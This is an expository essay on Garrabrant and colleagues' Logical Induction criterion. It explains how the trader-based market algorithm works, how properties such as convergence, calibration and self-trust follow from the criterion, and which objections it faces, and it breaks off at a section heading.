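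Now suppose a new sentence of this kind appears every day, and the deductive process proves each one the next day. Before weighting, the 20-cent trader sells a third of a share each day at 53.3 cents a share and then owes a dollar a share, so it loses about 15.6 cents a day. On the seventh day its losses pass $1. The version with a budget of $1 stops trading, and the trader's total weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8. Each further dollar of losses halves the weight again. As the weight falls, the price rises from 53.3 cents to 60, then to about 64 and 67, and approaches 70.

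It would stay there if these were the only two traders, even though every sentence is true. But suppose the third trader on the list, with weight 1/8, buys one share at any price. Once the 20-cent trader hardly counts, this buyer pushes the price up to 95 cents. Now the 70-cent trader is selling true sentences for less than they are worth. When it has lost its earlier winnings and a dollar more, its weight falls to 1/4, and the price reaches a dollar.

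Logical relations affect the prices in the same way. A trader that buys φ and "not φ" for 45 cents each gains in every plausible world, so Budgeter never has to restrain it, while the traders that sell to it use up their budgets. As the sellers lose weight, the sum of the two prices moves towards a dollar. This process doesn't require interpreting φ, and MarketMaker needs no information about how the two sentences are related.

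### Which steps were new

Most of this construction comes from textbooks or from earlier work by the same people. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method of listing polynomial-time programs "standard". The weights, which halve with each program on the list, follow Solomonoff's mixture of predictors. Economists have used fixed-point theorems since the 1950s to prove that markets have equilibrium prices, and Taylor had worked with one in research on reflective oracles. Work on defensive forecasting had already used continuity to find a price at which a bettor cannot gain.

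Budgeter required more thought. Since a trader may hold shares that never pay out, its wealth has no single value to compare with the budget. Budgeter therefore has to check every world that is still plausible and reduce the trader's order without making it discontinuous. This is careful engineering more than deep mathematics, and the proofs about it use only elementary algebra.

The bolder departure from Solomonoff induction is that the experts on the list trade and do not have to predict anything. But the criterion is itself stated in terms of traders, so the most inventive part of the algorithm is already in the definition it satisfies.

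The algorithm doesn't depend on one particular trick, since Garrabrant and colleagues describe several variants. In one, traders see no prices and instead sample truth values at random, with each sentence coming out true with probability equal to its price. *Logical Induction* also mentions traders whose orders are relations, so that more than one order is acceptable at the same price. The blog post *Market Logic I* sketches a market of this type, where a trader may buy below 3 cents and sell above 3 cents, as long as it accepts any order in between at exactly 3 cents. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to such relations, then guarantees suitable prices.

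*Market Logic I* gives an example with two traders. Alice has 70 cents to spend on a good that will turn out to be worth between nothing and a dollar, and Bob has 30 cents to bet against it. The market price is 70 cents. Alice buys one share, and Bob sells one for 70 cents, which together with his own money covers the dollar he might owe. Whatever the good turns out to be worth, one trader's gain equals the other's loss, so the market maker takes no risk. These traders' wealth grows when they win, while a successful trader in the published algorithm keeps its starting weight. A construction that still works after so many changes was probably not hard to find for people who knew what they were looking for.

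The published proof supports this without relying on anyone's memory. The construction takes up about nine of the roughly 130 pages of *Logical Induction*, while the proofs of the properties that follow from the criterion take up more than fifty. Short proofs can be hard to find, but each part of this one corresponds to a clause of the criterion. MarketMaker needs continuity, Budgeter needs bounded losses, TradingFirm needs the limit on computing time, and the weights work only because the criterion lets a trader win any finite amount. Anyone who had the whole definition would have had strong hints about how to satisfy it.

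### One day and six months

Garrabrant says the first version of the algorithm took a day, whereas finding any algorithm that passed the Benford test had taken about six months. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* reports that he expected writing up the earlier algorithm, which met a single desideratum, to be "a chore", and that he asked MIRI for a summer job to do it.

About six months passed between February 2016 and the publication of the criterion. Garrabrant writes that the group put a lot of effort into making the theory clean, but that "we didn't really have to make the algorithm better". Part of the delay came from uncertainty, for much of that time, about whether to make the theory public at all.

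*Market Logic I* describes an earlier draft that had special rules for exchanging shares. A trader that owned a fifth of a share of S and a fifth of a share of "not S" could exchange both for 20 cents. If S cost 50 cents and "not S" cost 45, the trader could buy the two fifths for 19 cents and make a penny. This forced the two prices towards a total of a dollar, and each of the other logical connectives could have a similar rule. The published version achieves the same thing more cleanly by replacing these rules with one general definition. It lets traders bet on every Boolean combination of sentences and values their holdings in worlds that obey Boolean logic.

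This changed the criterion itself, because it affects what counts as a trader's worth. The draft probably came later, given how much had to happen on that one day, and if it did, Garrabrant and Taylor can't have had the finished criterion in February. The premise that an algorithm followed quickly is right, but it is misleading if it suggests that a complete definition came first, because the statement of the criterion kept changing after the construction worked.

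That makes the speed somewhat weaker evidence, because it is easier to satisfy a definition quickly if one is free to adjust it. Still, the algorithm does not seem to have been failing before the later adjustments. Garrabrant says that the first thing they found had basically all the properties in the final paper, and the months of work went into the definitions and proofs. If the construction had been the hard part, one would expect a series of algorithms that failed or needed repair, as there had been for the Benford test.

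### What the quick construction cost

One reason Garrabrant and Taylor could find a market so quickly is that the criterion doesn't limit how long the reasoner may take. The construction can therefore find any number or list it needs by searching through all the candidates.

If the traders have orders for 100 sentences on some day and MarketMaker uses only prices in whole cents, there are 101^100 possible price lists, or about 10^200. Budgeter may have to check up to 2^100 truth assignments, about 10^30, for each trader and budget. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm because it depends heavily on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. They call the running time of logical inductors "abysmal" and say that nobody should use them in practice.

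A trader's position on the list also matters, because trader k joins on day k. There are 2^100 programs that are exactly 100 bits long, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters. In any ordering, more than 99.9% of them come after position 10^27, so the algorithm does not start to run them until after day 10^27.

Even after a trader joins, the guarantee is weak. The inequality for F's worth, together with MarketMaker's limit of a dollar, implies that trader k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most

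3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

The upper limit on what trader 10 can gain with a budget of $5 is $98,304. For trader 1,000, the limit is more than 10^300 dollars. A trader may gain far less, but the proof gives no tighter limit, and a mistake in the prices can last until the trader has won that much.

A cleverer construction could do better on some of these points. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then finding nearly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They say experiments were still needed to find out whether this would learn logical patterns well.

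Other limits come from the criterion itself, so no construction can avoid them. Any logical inductor over arithmetic needs more than polynomial time to calculate its prices, as the sentences about their own prices show. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate how long to wait for a logical inductor to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin, and output a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of a dollar. One could then search for a proof of φ while also trying smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the one given on which the price is outside the margin. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price settles below a dollar and the second search succeeds. Either way, one learns whether φ is provable, which no program can determine for every sentence of arithmetic.

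## How the desired properties follow from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their theorems about logical inductors from the criterion alone, so the theorems hold for any market that meets it, whatever algorithm computes the prices. They don't depend on the published algorithm, which is far too slow to use.

Most of the proofs start with a market that lacks some desirable property and describe an efficient trader, whose orders vary continuously with prices, that exploits this failure to make unlimited gains at limited risk. The market is therefore not a logical inductor. The trader only has to exist, so its program may contain numbers that nobody knows how to find, such as the day on which a certain proof will appear.

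Garrabrant and colleagues explain informally that if prices fail to reflect a pattern that a polynomial-time method can identify, a clever trader can profit from it. Proving the properties is harder than this suggests, because the trader must also limit its losses until its bets on the pattern pay off.

### Prices settle down, and their limits are coherent

The first theorem is that the price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a gambler who buys low and sells high makes at least 20 cents a cycle.

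The criterion doesn't allow him as a trader, because his orders jump at 40 and 60 cents. A trader that buys on every cheap day could also face unlimited possible losses. It might buy 10 shares before the price recovers, then 100 the next time, then 1,000. It profits from each batch, but the shares it holds are worthless in some plausible worlds.

One formula solves both problems. If the trader already holds H shares, its order for the day is

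(1 − H) × b − H × s,

where b is a buying signal and s a selling signal. The buying signal is 0 at 45 cents or more, 1 at 40 cents or less, and changes evenly in between. The selling signal rises from 0 at 55 cents to 1 at 60. The trader therefore always holds between zero and one share. It may now buy at almost 45 cents and sell at just over 55, so the guaranteed profit drops from 20 cents a cycle to 10, but it is never more than 50 cents behind. The proof doesn't use the deductive process at all.

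Limit coherence means that the limiting prices form a probability distribution over the consistent worlds. By a theorem of Gaifman's, they do if they meet three conditions. Theorems must get 1, refutable sentences must get 0, and if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the probability of "φ or ψ" must be the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose the limits violate the last condition, with φ and ψ at 30 cents each and "φ or ψ" at 50. A trader can buy "φ or ψ" for 50 cents every day and sell φ and ψ separately for 60 in total. Once the deductive process has ruled out both being true, the payoffs cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 10 cents from each day's trade.

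The informal argument leaves out very little here. The trader must start after the prices have nearly settled and the relevant proof has appeared, so its program contains that day as a constant. From then on it places the same order every day, which is trivially continuous, and each trade is immediately profitable. Garrabrant and colleagues, in the short 2017 version, call the method analogous to standard Dutch book arguments, and the trader is in effect repeating one such Dutch book every day.

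### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

Unlike limit coherence, provability induction restricts prices on particular days. If a program can write out the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... in polynomial time, then the price of φₙ on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the deductive process takes vastly longer than n days to prove φₙ.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For any single input n, the theory can prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2, because running the program would show it. Since each of these claims is provable and takes almost no time to write down, a logical inductor learns to price the nth claim near a dollar by day n, long before the program finishes running. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come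 to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

Suppose the price of φₙ on day n is below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share, wait for φₙ to be proved, make a profit of at least 10 cents and start again. Making this argument rigorous requires gradual thresholds, a limit on unsettled bets, and a way for the trader to find out when a slow proof has arrived.

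For example, let U be the number of shares the trader has bought in sentences it has not yet seen proved. On day n it buys (1 − U) × b shares of φₙ, where b rises from 0 at a price of 95 cents to 1 at 90 cents. It never holds more than one share in sentences it has not seen proved, so it risks at most a dollar. To calculate U, its program searches for proofs for n steps on day n, as in the bets on sentences about their own prices. It finds each proof eventually, because every φₙ is a theorem. The trader skips many mispriced sentences while it waits, but if the mispricing never ends, it buys an unlimited number of shares and gains at least 5 cents on each. Once it has seen proofs of the sentences behind k of its shares, its net worth is at least 0.05k − 1 dollars in every plausible world.

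The theorem is stated for the nth sentence on the nth day, but the market also learns to believe two new theorems a day, because the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form a polynomial-time sequence. The same holds for any polynomial speed. The theorem does not bound how long the learning takes to begin.

Several other results now follow easily. If a fast method lists programs that all halt, each claim "this program halts" is a theorem, since a completed run proves it. The market's probability on day n that the nth program halts therefore approaches 1 as n grows, without the market running the programs. Similarly, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f and each n, it proves that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns the nth of these claims a probability on day n that approaches 1, however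 fast f grows. But its probability that no contradiction has a proof of any length stays strictly between 0 and 1.

### Digits that look random

Explaining Savage's 10% probability for a distant digit of pi requires defining what it means for a fixed sequence to look random. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with weightings, which give each sentence in a sequence a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must sum to infinity, and they may be continuous functions of the market's prices so far, provided that a program can write the formulas for them in polynomial time. A sequence of provable or refutable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted proportion of true sentences approaches p under every such weighting. They prove that, for such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

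The trader from provability induction also works here, selling instead of buying. Suppose p is 10% but the price is above 20 cents infinitely often. The trader sells (1 − U) × s shares, where s rises from 0 at 15 cents to 1 at 20, and U now counts the shares it has sold in sentences it has not yet seen proved or refuted. This time it loses some bets, but its sale sizes are themselves a weighting of the permitted kind, so in the long run only about 10% of the shares it sells pay out. It receives at least 15 cents a share and pays out about 10 on average, so it gains at least about 5 cents a share on average. An early run of losses costs it only a finite amount.

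The proof is short because the definition of a random sequence guarantees exactly what the trader needs. This definition differs from the one in the generalised Benford test, where programs with a fixed time limit selected the sentences and the proportion of truths had to approach p at a stated rate. Logical Induction requires no rate, but it allows the weights to depend on the market's own prices, which take more than polynomial time to calculate. Whether a sequence counts as random therefore depends partly on the market. An irreducible pattern from the older test would count as random for the market only if that test's programs had enough time to calculate those prices. The two definitions are close, but deriving one from the other takes a further argument. Applying either to the digits of pi also requires an unproved assumption.

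The definition excludes some sequences that ought to count. Suppose one sentence depends on whether a certain distant digit of pi is even, the next 10 all depend on another digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence 50%. But each group is larger than all the earlier ones combined, as with the growing batches of predictions about coin flips, so the proportion of true sentences never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only weightings that put a limited total weight on the days between n and f(n), for some function f that leaves time to learn the answers. This is much like the thinned-out series of predictions in the EvOp algorithm. With this change, they prove that prices approach 50% in the example if the digits are hard to predict.

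If a market prices infinitely many sentences in a sequence at about 80 cents, the proportion of these that are true converges to about 80%, provided it converges at all. If it doesn't converge, it keeps returning to about 80%. In the example with groups, even a sensible reasoner looks badly calibrated most of the time.

Calibration is also easy to fake. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could raise the success rate of her 80% predictions by giving 80% to statements she is sure of. They therefore prove a stronger result about bias, the average difference between price and truth under any permitted weighting. If this average converges, it converges to zero. It must converge if a fast program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one comes up.

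### Sentences that nobody can settle

A different kind of trader enforces non-dogmatism. Suppose the theory does not refute φ, but the price of φ falls towards zero. The trader buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. It spends less than a dollar in total but accumulates shares without limit. Every day there is some plausible world in which φ is true, and in such worlds the trader's worth grows without limit. The price must therefore converge to something above zero. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the limit below a dollar for any sentence the theory does not prove.

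This trader may never receive any money. It exploits the market only because the criterion counts gains that are unlimited in some plausible worlds, even if not in others. The traders used to prove convergence, limit coherence, provability induction and pseudorandom frequencies all gain in every plausible world, so those theorems would still hold if the definition of exploitation required this.

Non-dogmatism depends on a detail in the definition of exploitation. It would fail if a trader had to gain without limit in every plausible world to count as exploiting the market. Let φ be undecidable. A logical inductor for the theory with "not φ" added as an axiom has a price for φ that goes to zero. If some efficient trader gained without limit against it in every world plausible under the original theory, that trader would also gain in the worlds where φ is false. It would then exploit the market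 under the enlarged theory, which no efficient trader can do. So no efficient trader would count as exploiting this market under the original theory, even though the market is dogmatic about φ.

The stronger version of non-dogmatism, about infinite sets of axioms, takes about three pages to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting probability of an unrefuted sentence is at least a constant times 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. In the limit, a logical inductor gives every finite string of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it.

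The conditional probability of φ given ψ is defined as usual, as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because a market in its early days might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. Even with the cap, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ as an extra axiom, so all the other theorems apply to them. If the theory refutes ψ, this guarantee is empty, because from some day on no world is plausible, so no trader can exploit any market and every market counts as a logical inductor.

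### Where the work was not routine

Many of the desired properties concern several sentences at once. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues work with bundles of the form

A = c + a₁φ₁ + ... + aₖφₖ,

where the coefficients may depend continuously on prices but their total size stays below a fixed bound. Their generalised provability induction covers any sequence of bundles that a program can write out in polynomial time. If the nth bundle is worth at least b in every consistent world, its price on day n is at least b in the limit.

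This helps with the slow program, for example. For a given input, none of the claims "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" has to be a theorem, but a bundle with one share of each is worth exactly a dollar, so their prices on day n add up to about a dollar. Similarly, if exactly three of every seven sentences are true, and it is hard to tell which, the seven prices add up to about $3. These results imply inductive coherence, the stronger form of limit coherence that Garrabrant proposed in July 2015.

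Other proofs use trades that profit from price changes rather than from a sentence being proved or disproved. Suppose each φₙ costs 5 cents on day n but climbs to 10 cents on some unpredictable later day. A trader can profit by buying on day n and selling after the rise. To do so repeatedly, it has to keep track of many purchases, each with its own waiting time, and limit its total risk. The resulting theorem, preemptive learning, implies that if every φₙ will eventually reach 10 cents, its price on day n must approach at least 10 cents as n grows.

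The proofs in the appendix therefore begin with about six pages on repeatable returns. The main result is that no efficient method can keep finding trades that earn a fixed rate of return against a logical inductor. If such a method existed, a trader could use it to put a limited stake into one trade, wait until the profit was certain in every plausible world, and then repeat the process. This result removes the need to design a complete trader for every theorem.

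The general tools were hard to develop, but they made later proofs much shorter. The proofs of five theorems about consistency and halting all start on the same page. Garrabrant and colleagues give longer, self-contained proofs of several main theorems because the shorter proofs in the appendix need "significantly more machinery". The properties all follow from the criterion, but much of the credit for showing this belongs to the people who developed the tools.

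### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Introspection needs only a few lines once the theorem about bundles is available. Let ψₙ be the claim that the price of φₙ on day n lies between a and b. Let wₙ be a weight that is 0 if the price is outside this range, 1 if it is inside by more than a margin δ, and changes evenly in between. Now consider the bundle

wₙ × (1 − ψₙ).

It is worth nothing in any consistent world, because either wₙ is 0 or ψₙ is true. Its price must therefore approach zero. Whenever the price of φₙ is inside the range by more than δ, wₙ is 1, so the price of ψₙ must be close to a dollar. The same argument with the complementary weight shows that the price of ψₙ must be close to zero when the price of φₙ is well outside the range. In the published theorem, the margin δ shrinks to zero over time.

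The theorem includes the margin because the criterion requires continuity, which rules out a weight that jumps from 0 to 1. The margin also keeps the theorem consistent with the paradoxical sentences about their own prices. Those prices settle so close to a threshold that no efficient trader can predict which side they will be on.

For beliefs about the future, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of an uncertain quantity X between 0 and 1. On day n, Eₙ(X) is the average price of the n claims "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If the four prices on day 4 are $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents, the expected value is 0.6. The usual method, which multiplies each possible range of values by its probability and adds the results, could give an answer above 1 if the market's prices do not yet reflect that X has only one value.

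The self-trust theorem compares beliefs on day n with beliefs on a later day f(n), where a program can calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Take a polynomial-time sequence of sentences φₙ, a polynomial-time sequence of positive fractions δₙ, and a sequence of fractional probabilities pₙ, which may depend continuously on prices. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Let Sₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, 1 if it exceeds pₙ by more than δₙ, and change evenly in between. Then

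lim inf [ Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Sₙ) − pₙ × Eₙ(Sₙ) ] ≥ 0 as n → ∞.

Dividing by Eₙ(Sₙ) gives the intuitive meaning. Conditional on later giving φₙ a probability above 95%, the reasoner should already give it at least about 95%, even if she now thinks φₙ unlikely. The division makes sense only if Eₙ(Sₙ) stays away from zero. If Eₙ(Sₙ) tends to zero because she grows surer that she won't hold the later belief, the inequality holds trivially.

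A version with a sharp threshold would be false. Let φₙ be the claim that φₙ's own price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents. If the reasoner supposes that this price will be 50 cents or more, she should conclude that φₙ is false, but the sharp version would require her to give it a probability of at least 50%.

The theorem follows from a more general one, which allows any weight w that depends continuously on the later prices:

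Eₙ(X × w) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(X) × w).

Let X be 1(φₙ) and w be Sₙ. The later expected value of 1(φₙ) approximately equals the later price of φₙ, which is above pₙ wherever Sₙ is positive.

The original desideratum was that a reasoner should expect her later beliefs to be more accurate. The self-trust theorem is about deferring to those beliefs, but the general theorem also covers accuracy. If w is the later price, a short calculation shows that, in the limit, the reasoner's expected squared error is no greater later than it is now. Suppose she gives a sentence a probability of 50% and expects to move to 90% or 10% with equal chances. Her expected squared error is 0.25 now and 0.09 later.

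### The scorecard

Garrabrant and colleagues say they designed their algorithm to meet only desiderata 1 and 12, and that 2 to 11 follow. The table gives their verdict on all seventeen desiderata, with the main qualifications.

| Desideratum | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Designed in |
| 2. Limit coherence | Follows |
| 3. Approximate coherence | Follows for polynomial-time sequences, as n grows |
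| 4. Statistical patterns | Follows for sequences that look random to the market |
| 5. Calibration | Follows where frequencies converge |
| 6. Non-dogmatism | Follows for limiting probabilities |
| 7. Non-dogmatism about infinite sets of axioms | Follows for limiting probabilities |
| 8. Matching Solomonoff's mixture | Follows in the limit, up to a constant factor |
| 9. Conditional probabilities | Follows |
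| 10. Introspection | Follows outside a shrinking margin |
| 11. Self-trust | Follows with gradual thresholds |
| 12. Resistance to Dutch books in practice | Designed in |
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | Fails, since it conflicts with 1 and 2 |
| 14. Practical speed | Fails |
| 15. Focus on questions that matter for decisions | Fails |
| 16. Sensible answers about impossible premises | Unclear |
| 17. Credit for explaining old evidence | Unclear |

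The failure to satisfy Gaifman inductivity does not count against this criterion in particular, because no computable method with coherent limits can have that property. The next two failures are real gaps, since the algorithm is impractical and has no way to decide which questions to spend computation on.

### How much the agreement is worth

The claim about desiderata 1 and 12 describes the logic of the paper better than its history. Garrabrant valued the idea of a gambler because it enforced both limit coherence and good behaviour on the Benford test. A criterion that didn't imply these two properties would have been discarded, so the fact that this one implies them is weak evidence that it captures anything more general.

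Self-trust, conditional probabilities and the comparison with Solomonoff's mixture are better evidence. They were not part of the combined problem from October 2015, and nothing in Garrabrant's account suggests that he chose the criterion to get them. If the criterion merely joined the two earlier requirements, there would be no obvious reason for it to imply these other properties.

The same people compiled the list and proved the theorems, which weakens this evidence because they could have favoured desiderata they knew they could meet. But they included five that they did not claim to meet and traced most of the list to earlier authors.

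The formal versions need more scrutiny. Garrabrant and colleagues stated many of them in terms of polynomial-time sequences, prices on day n and weights that vary continuously with the market, because proofs about traders rely on these notions. The formal version of self-trust matches the informal idea when checked separately, but some of the others leave out part of what was originally wanted. For example, approximate coherence was first illustrated with two possible outputs of one program on the input 7. The theorem covers an infinite sequence of such pairs and guarantees nothing about that particular pair.

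The criterion falls further short of guaranteeing non-dogmatism. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors don't obey the natural form of the rule, which forbids extreme probabilities for any sentence that nobody has yet proved or refuted. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market satisfies the criterion.

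"Logical Induction" concludes that its criterion "captures a portion" of good reasoning about logic, and compares it to the Dutch book condition, which supports Bayesian probability theory because so many good properties follow from it. In the classical case the converse also holds, since a reasoner with coherent probabilities cannot fall victim to a Dutch book. The theorems about logical inductors show only that the criterion implies the properties, so a different criterion might imply the same ten.

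## Whether it is the right criterion

People who call a criterion right may mean that it is uniquely correct, so that every good reasoner meets it and everyone who meets it reasons well. They may mean only that it is fruitful, leading to theorems, applications and better definitions. Or they may mean that it is a first adequate standard, which some program can meet and which rules out the obvious failures, even if a better one later replaces it. Garrabrant and colleagues raise several objections to their own criterion.

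### No advice for today

The most common objection is that the guarantees concern only the long run. *Logical Induction* proves that changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor relative to a given deductive process.

The reason is easiest to see when each day's list gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero, as in the published algorithm. Suppose a trader exploits the altered market. A second trader can make the same trades in the original market, except that it makes no trades on the altered days. Where the first trader's formulas use prices from those days, the second trader's program contains the altered prices as constants. Skipping finitely many days makes the second trader's worth differ from the first's by only a limited amount, so the second trader exploits the original market.

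Nobody can find out whether a reasoner meets the criterion by watching her, however long they watch. If she writes down a finite list of prices on each of the roughly 30,000 days of a human life, some logical inductor begins with the same lists, whatever the prices are. The criterion also gives her no reason to prefer one probability for Goldbach's conjecture over another today.

Garrabrant and colleagues often write that a logical inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner". By their definition, this means that for every margin there is some day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin of the right value. The definition puts no limit on how late day N can be, a weakness that the phrase "in a timely manner" can hide.

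No program can calculate that wait either. Repeating one sentence every day is a very simple pattern, so the proof that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor takes to recognise a theorem also covers patterns. This problem isn't peculiar to logical induction, because the proof uses only three facts about the prices: a program computes them, they approach a dollar for theorems, and they settle below a dollar for everything else. Any rival with calculable waiting times would have to give up one of these.

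Defenders can also point out that statisticians use standards of the same kind. A statistical method is consistent if its estimates approach the truth as the data grow, even if its first million estimates are far off. Statisticians still find consistency useful for rejecting methods, though they need other arguments to choose among those that remain.

One could strengthen the criterion by fixing a list of traders and a limit on how much each may win. Anyone could then check a market on a particular day, because the market would have failed if any trader had passed its limit in some plausible world. The published algorithm satisfies such limits, but they are huge and depend on an arbitrary numbering of programs. The criterion avoids these numbers by allowing any finite profit, which is also why it doesn't constrain today's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long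 an inductor takes to compute its prices and how quickly those prices converge, and leave measuring it as an open problem.

### Inductors that disagree forever

Any two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic agree in the limit about every sentence it proves or refutes. They can disagree forever about other sentences, even if they receive the same proofs. The published algorithm can produce such a pair, because it works with any ordering of the traders and allows the same trader to appear more than once.

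Let φ be the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes φ if all its theorems are true. Suppose a trader buys one share of φ a day when the price is 60 cents or less, nothing at 65 cents or more, and a proportionate amount in between. Suppose also that copies of this trader fill the first ten places on the list.

Suppose the price of φ settled below 60 cents. The ten copies would keep buying, exhausting one budget after another. After weighting, they would spend almost $2 in total at no more than 65 cents a share, getting about 3.07 shares or more. In plausible worlds where φ is true, their profit would approach at least $1.07. The other traders on the list can together lose at most about 0.2 cents after weighting. The combined trader would therefore gain more than a dollar in some plausible world, which MarketMaker never allows. So the price of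 φ must settle at 60 cents or more.

If the first ten places instead go to a trader that buys "not φ" on the same terms, the price of "not φ" settles at 60 cents or more, and that of φ at 40 cents or less. One inductor ends up assigning a probability of at least 60% to the consistency of arithmetic, and the other at most 40%. Most mathematicians would say that the second has gone wrong, but both meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their theorems do not imply that the limiting probability of consistency is particularly high.

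This counts against the idea that the criterion is uniquely correct, at least if that means it determines what to believe, but it does not show that the criterion is a bad constraint. Few people reject the classical rules of coherence because they allow a reasoner to start from any coherent probabilities, or Solomonoff's mixture because it depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs.

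The comparison isn't perfect, though, because two Bayesians who start with different probabilities often come to agree as evidence arrives. Here the deductive process confirms, for one length after another, that no proof of that length leads to a contradiction, but the two inductors never come to agree because the order of the traders has a permanent effect.

### Correct prices that fail the test

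The criterion also rejects some reasoners who are never wrong. Let P_∞ be the limit of a logical inductor's prices, and imagine a reasoner who uses P_∞ from the first day, and so prices every theorem at exactly a dollar.

A trader can exploit her by selling, on each day n, n shares of a theorem φₙ that the deductive process has not yet released. If the process releases theorems with proofs of at most n characters on day n, then φₙ can be the statement that a written-out sum of n² ones equals itself, which is too long to appear in such a proof. The trader receives n dollars and breaks even on the sale in worlds where φₙ is true. In some plausible worlds φₙ is still false, and the trader is at least n dollars ahead in those. It is therefore never behind in any plausible world, and its plausible worth has no upper limit.

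The trader never actually makes money, because every sentence it sells is true. It counts as exploiting the prices only because the definition considers every world the deductive process has not yet ruled out, including worlds where a sum doesn't equal itself.

For Peano arithmetic, no program can compute P_∞, so this reasoner's prices are not strictly a market. But the example also works for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can determine whether any given sentence is true. A reasoner could run that program and publish the correct answers from day 1, and she would still fail the criterion if the deductive process released them slowly.

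The trader can also exploit prices that are very close to correct but not exact. It can sell n shares of φₙ when the price is within 1/n³ of a dollar, and reduce the order gradually to zero as the gap widens to 2/n³. It then loses at most 2/n² dollars on day n, or less than $3.30 in total. If the price comes within 1/n³ of a dollar infinitely often, the trader's plausible worth still has no upper limit. So from some day on, a logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n must be more than 1/n³ below a dollar.

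In the comments on an introductory guide to the theory, one reader is troubled that the limit of a logical inductor is not itself a logical inductor, a result the reader attributes to the user Diffractor. Another commenter finds this puzzling but far from fatal, and describes a looser criterion, "weak logical induction", that allows prices to stay constant. The commenter says that this work is unpublished and credits Sam Eisenstat with most of the effort of finding the proof.

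The result depends on the difference between a market and a method. The criterion applies to a market relative to a single deductive process, whereas a method sets prices for any deductive process as its sentences arrive. For a single process, more markets meet the looser criterion than the original. But according to the commenter, a method that meets the looser criterion for every deductive process also meets the original for every process. The only extra markets are those with prices tailored to a particular process, which the commenter describes as foreknowledge instead of induction.

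This is plausible, because the definition of a deductive process doesn't require the released sentences to be true. A method that prices φₙ at a dollar before its release would do badly with a process that later released "not φₙ", because the trader's imaginary profits would then be real. A method that has to work with every process must allow for the release of either sentence, but a reasoner who already knows what one process will release need not.

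If the result is correct, the exact wording of the criterion matters less than it seems to, because two definitions that disagree about many individual markets would select the same general methods. This agreement is good evidence for the underlying idea, and it suggests that the published wording is one of several ways to express it. The commenter thinks the paper should have stated its criterion for methods rather than for individual markets. This would have excluded nothing important, since the published algorithm already works with any deductive process.

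But the evidence for all this is weak. The commenter states the theorem from memory and warns that it may need further technical assumptions. Without a published definition or proof, nobody else can check how much looser the weak criterion is.

### Thinking about everything

The criterion can also seem too strict. A program can calculate the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, then output whichever is true of "the nth digit is a 7" and "the nth digit is not a 7". Every sentence it outputs is a theorem, so by provability induction the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches a dollar as n grows. A logical inductor must therefore eventually price claims about the nth digit of pi almost correctly by day n.

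Under the criterion, Savage's 10% applies only to digits much further out. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits in positions given by the Ackermann function, which no known method could calculate in time. But someone who says 10% for the millionth digit on day one million, because she has had no reason to calculate it, does not seem irrational, even though she fails the criterion if she does the same for the nth digit on every day n.

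One reply is that the day number measures how long she has had to think, so she could have calculated the digit. Another is that the criterion is a template, and limiting the traders to faster programs would demand less of her. Neither reply removes the underlying problem, which is that a logical inductor must eventually learn every pattern a trader could bet on, whether or not anybody cares about the answer. A sensible person with limited time would ignore most of these patterns.

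Garrabrant and colleagues accept this criticism. They see no obvious way to make their algorithm concentrate on sentences that might prove or refute a particular conjecture, such as Goldbach's. They suggest that a separate program could direct the work, using a partly trained inductor to estimate which other facts are likely to be relevant. Sometimes the best use of the program's time might be to train the inductor further. They call these ideas "purely speculative".

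Similar doubts apply to how an inductor finds new explanations. It gets better at noticing patterns in facts it already has, which partly explains how old evidence can support a new theory. But it is harder to explain how anyone comes up with a theory such as general relativity. The algorithm "invents" theories by running through all polynomial-time methods of detecting patterns.

### Reasoning from false suppositions

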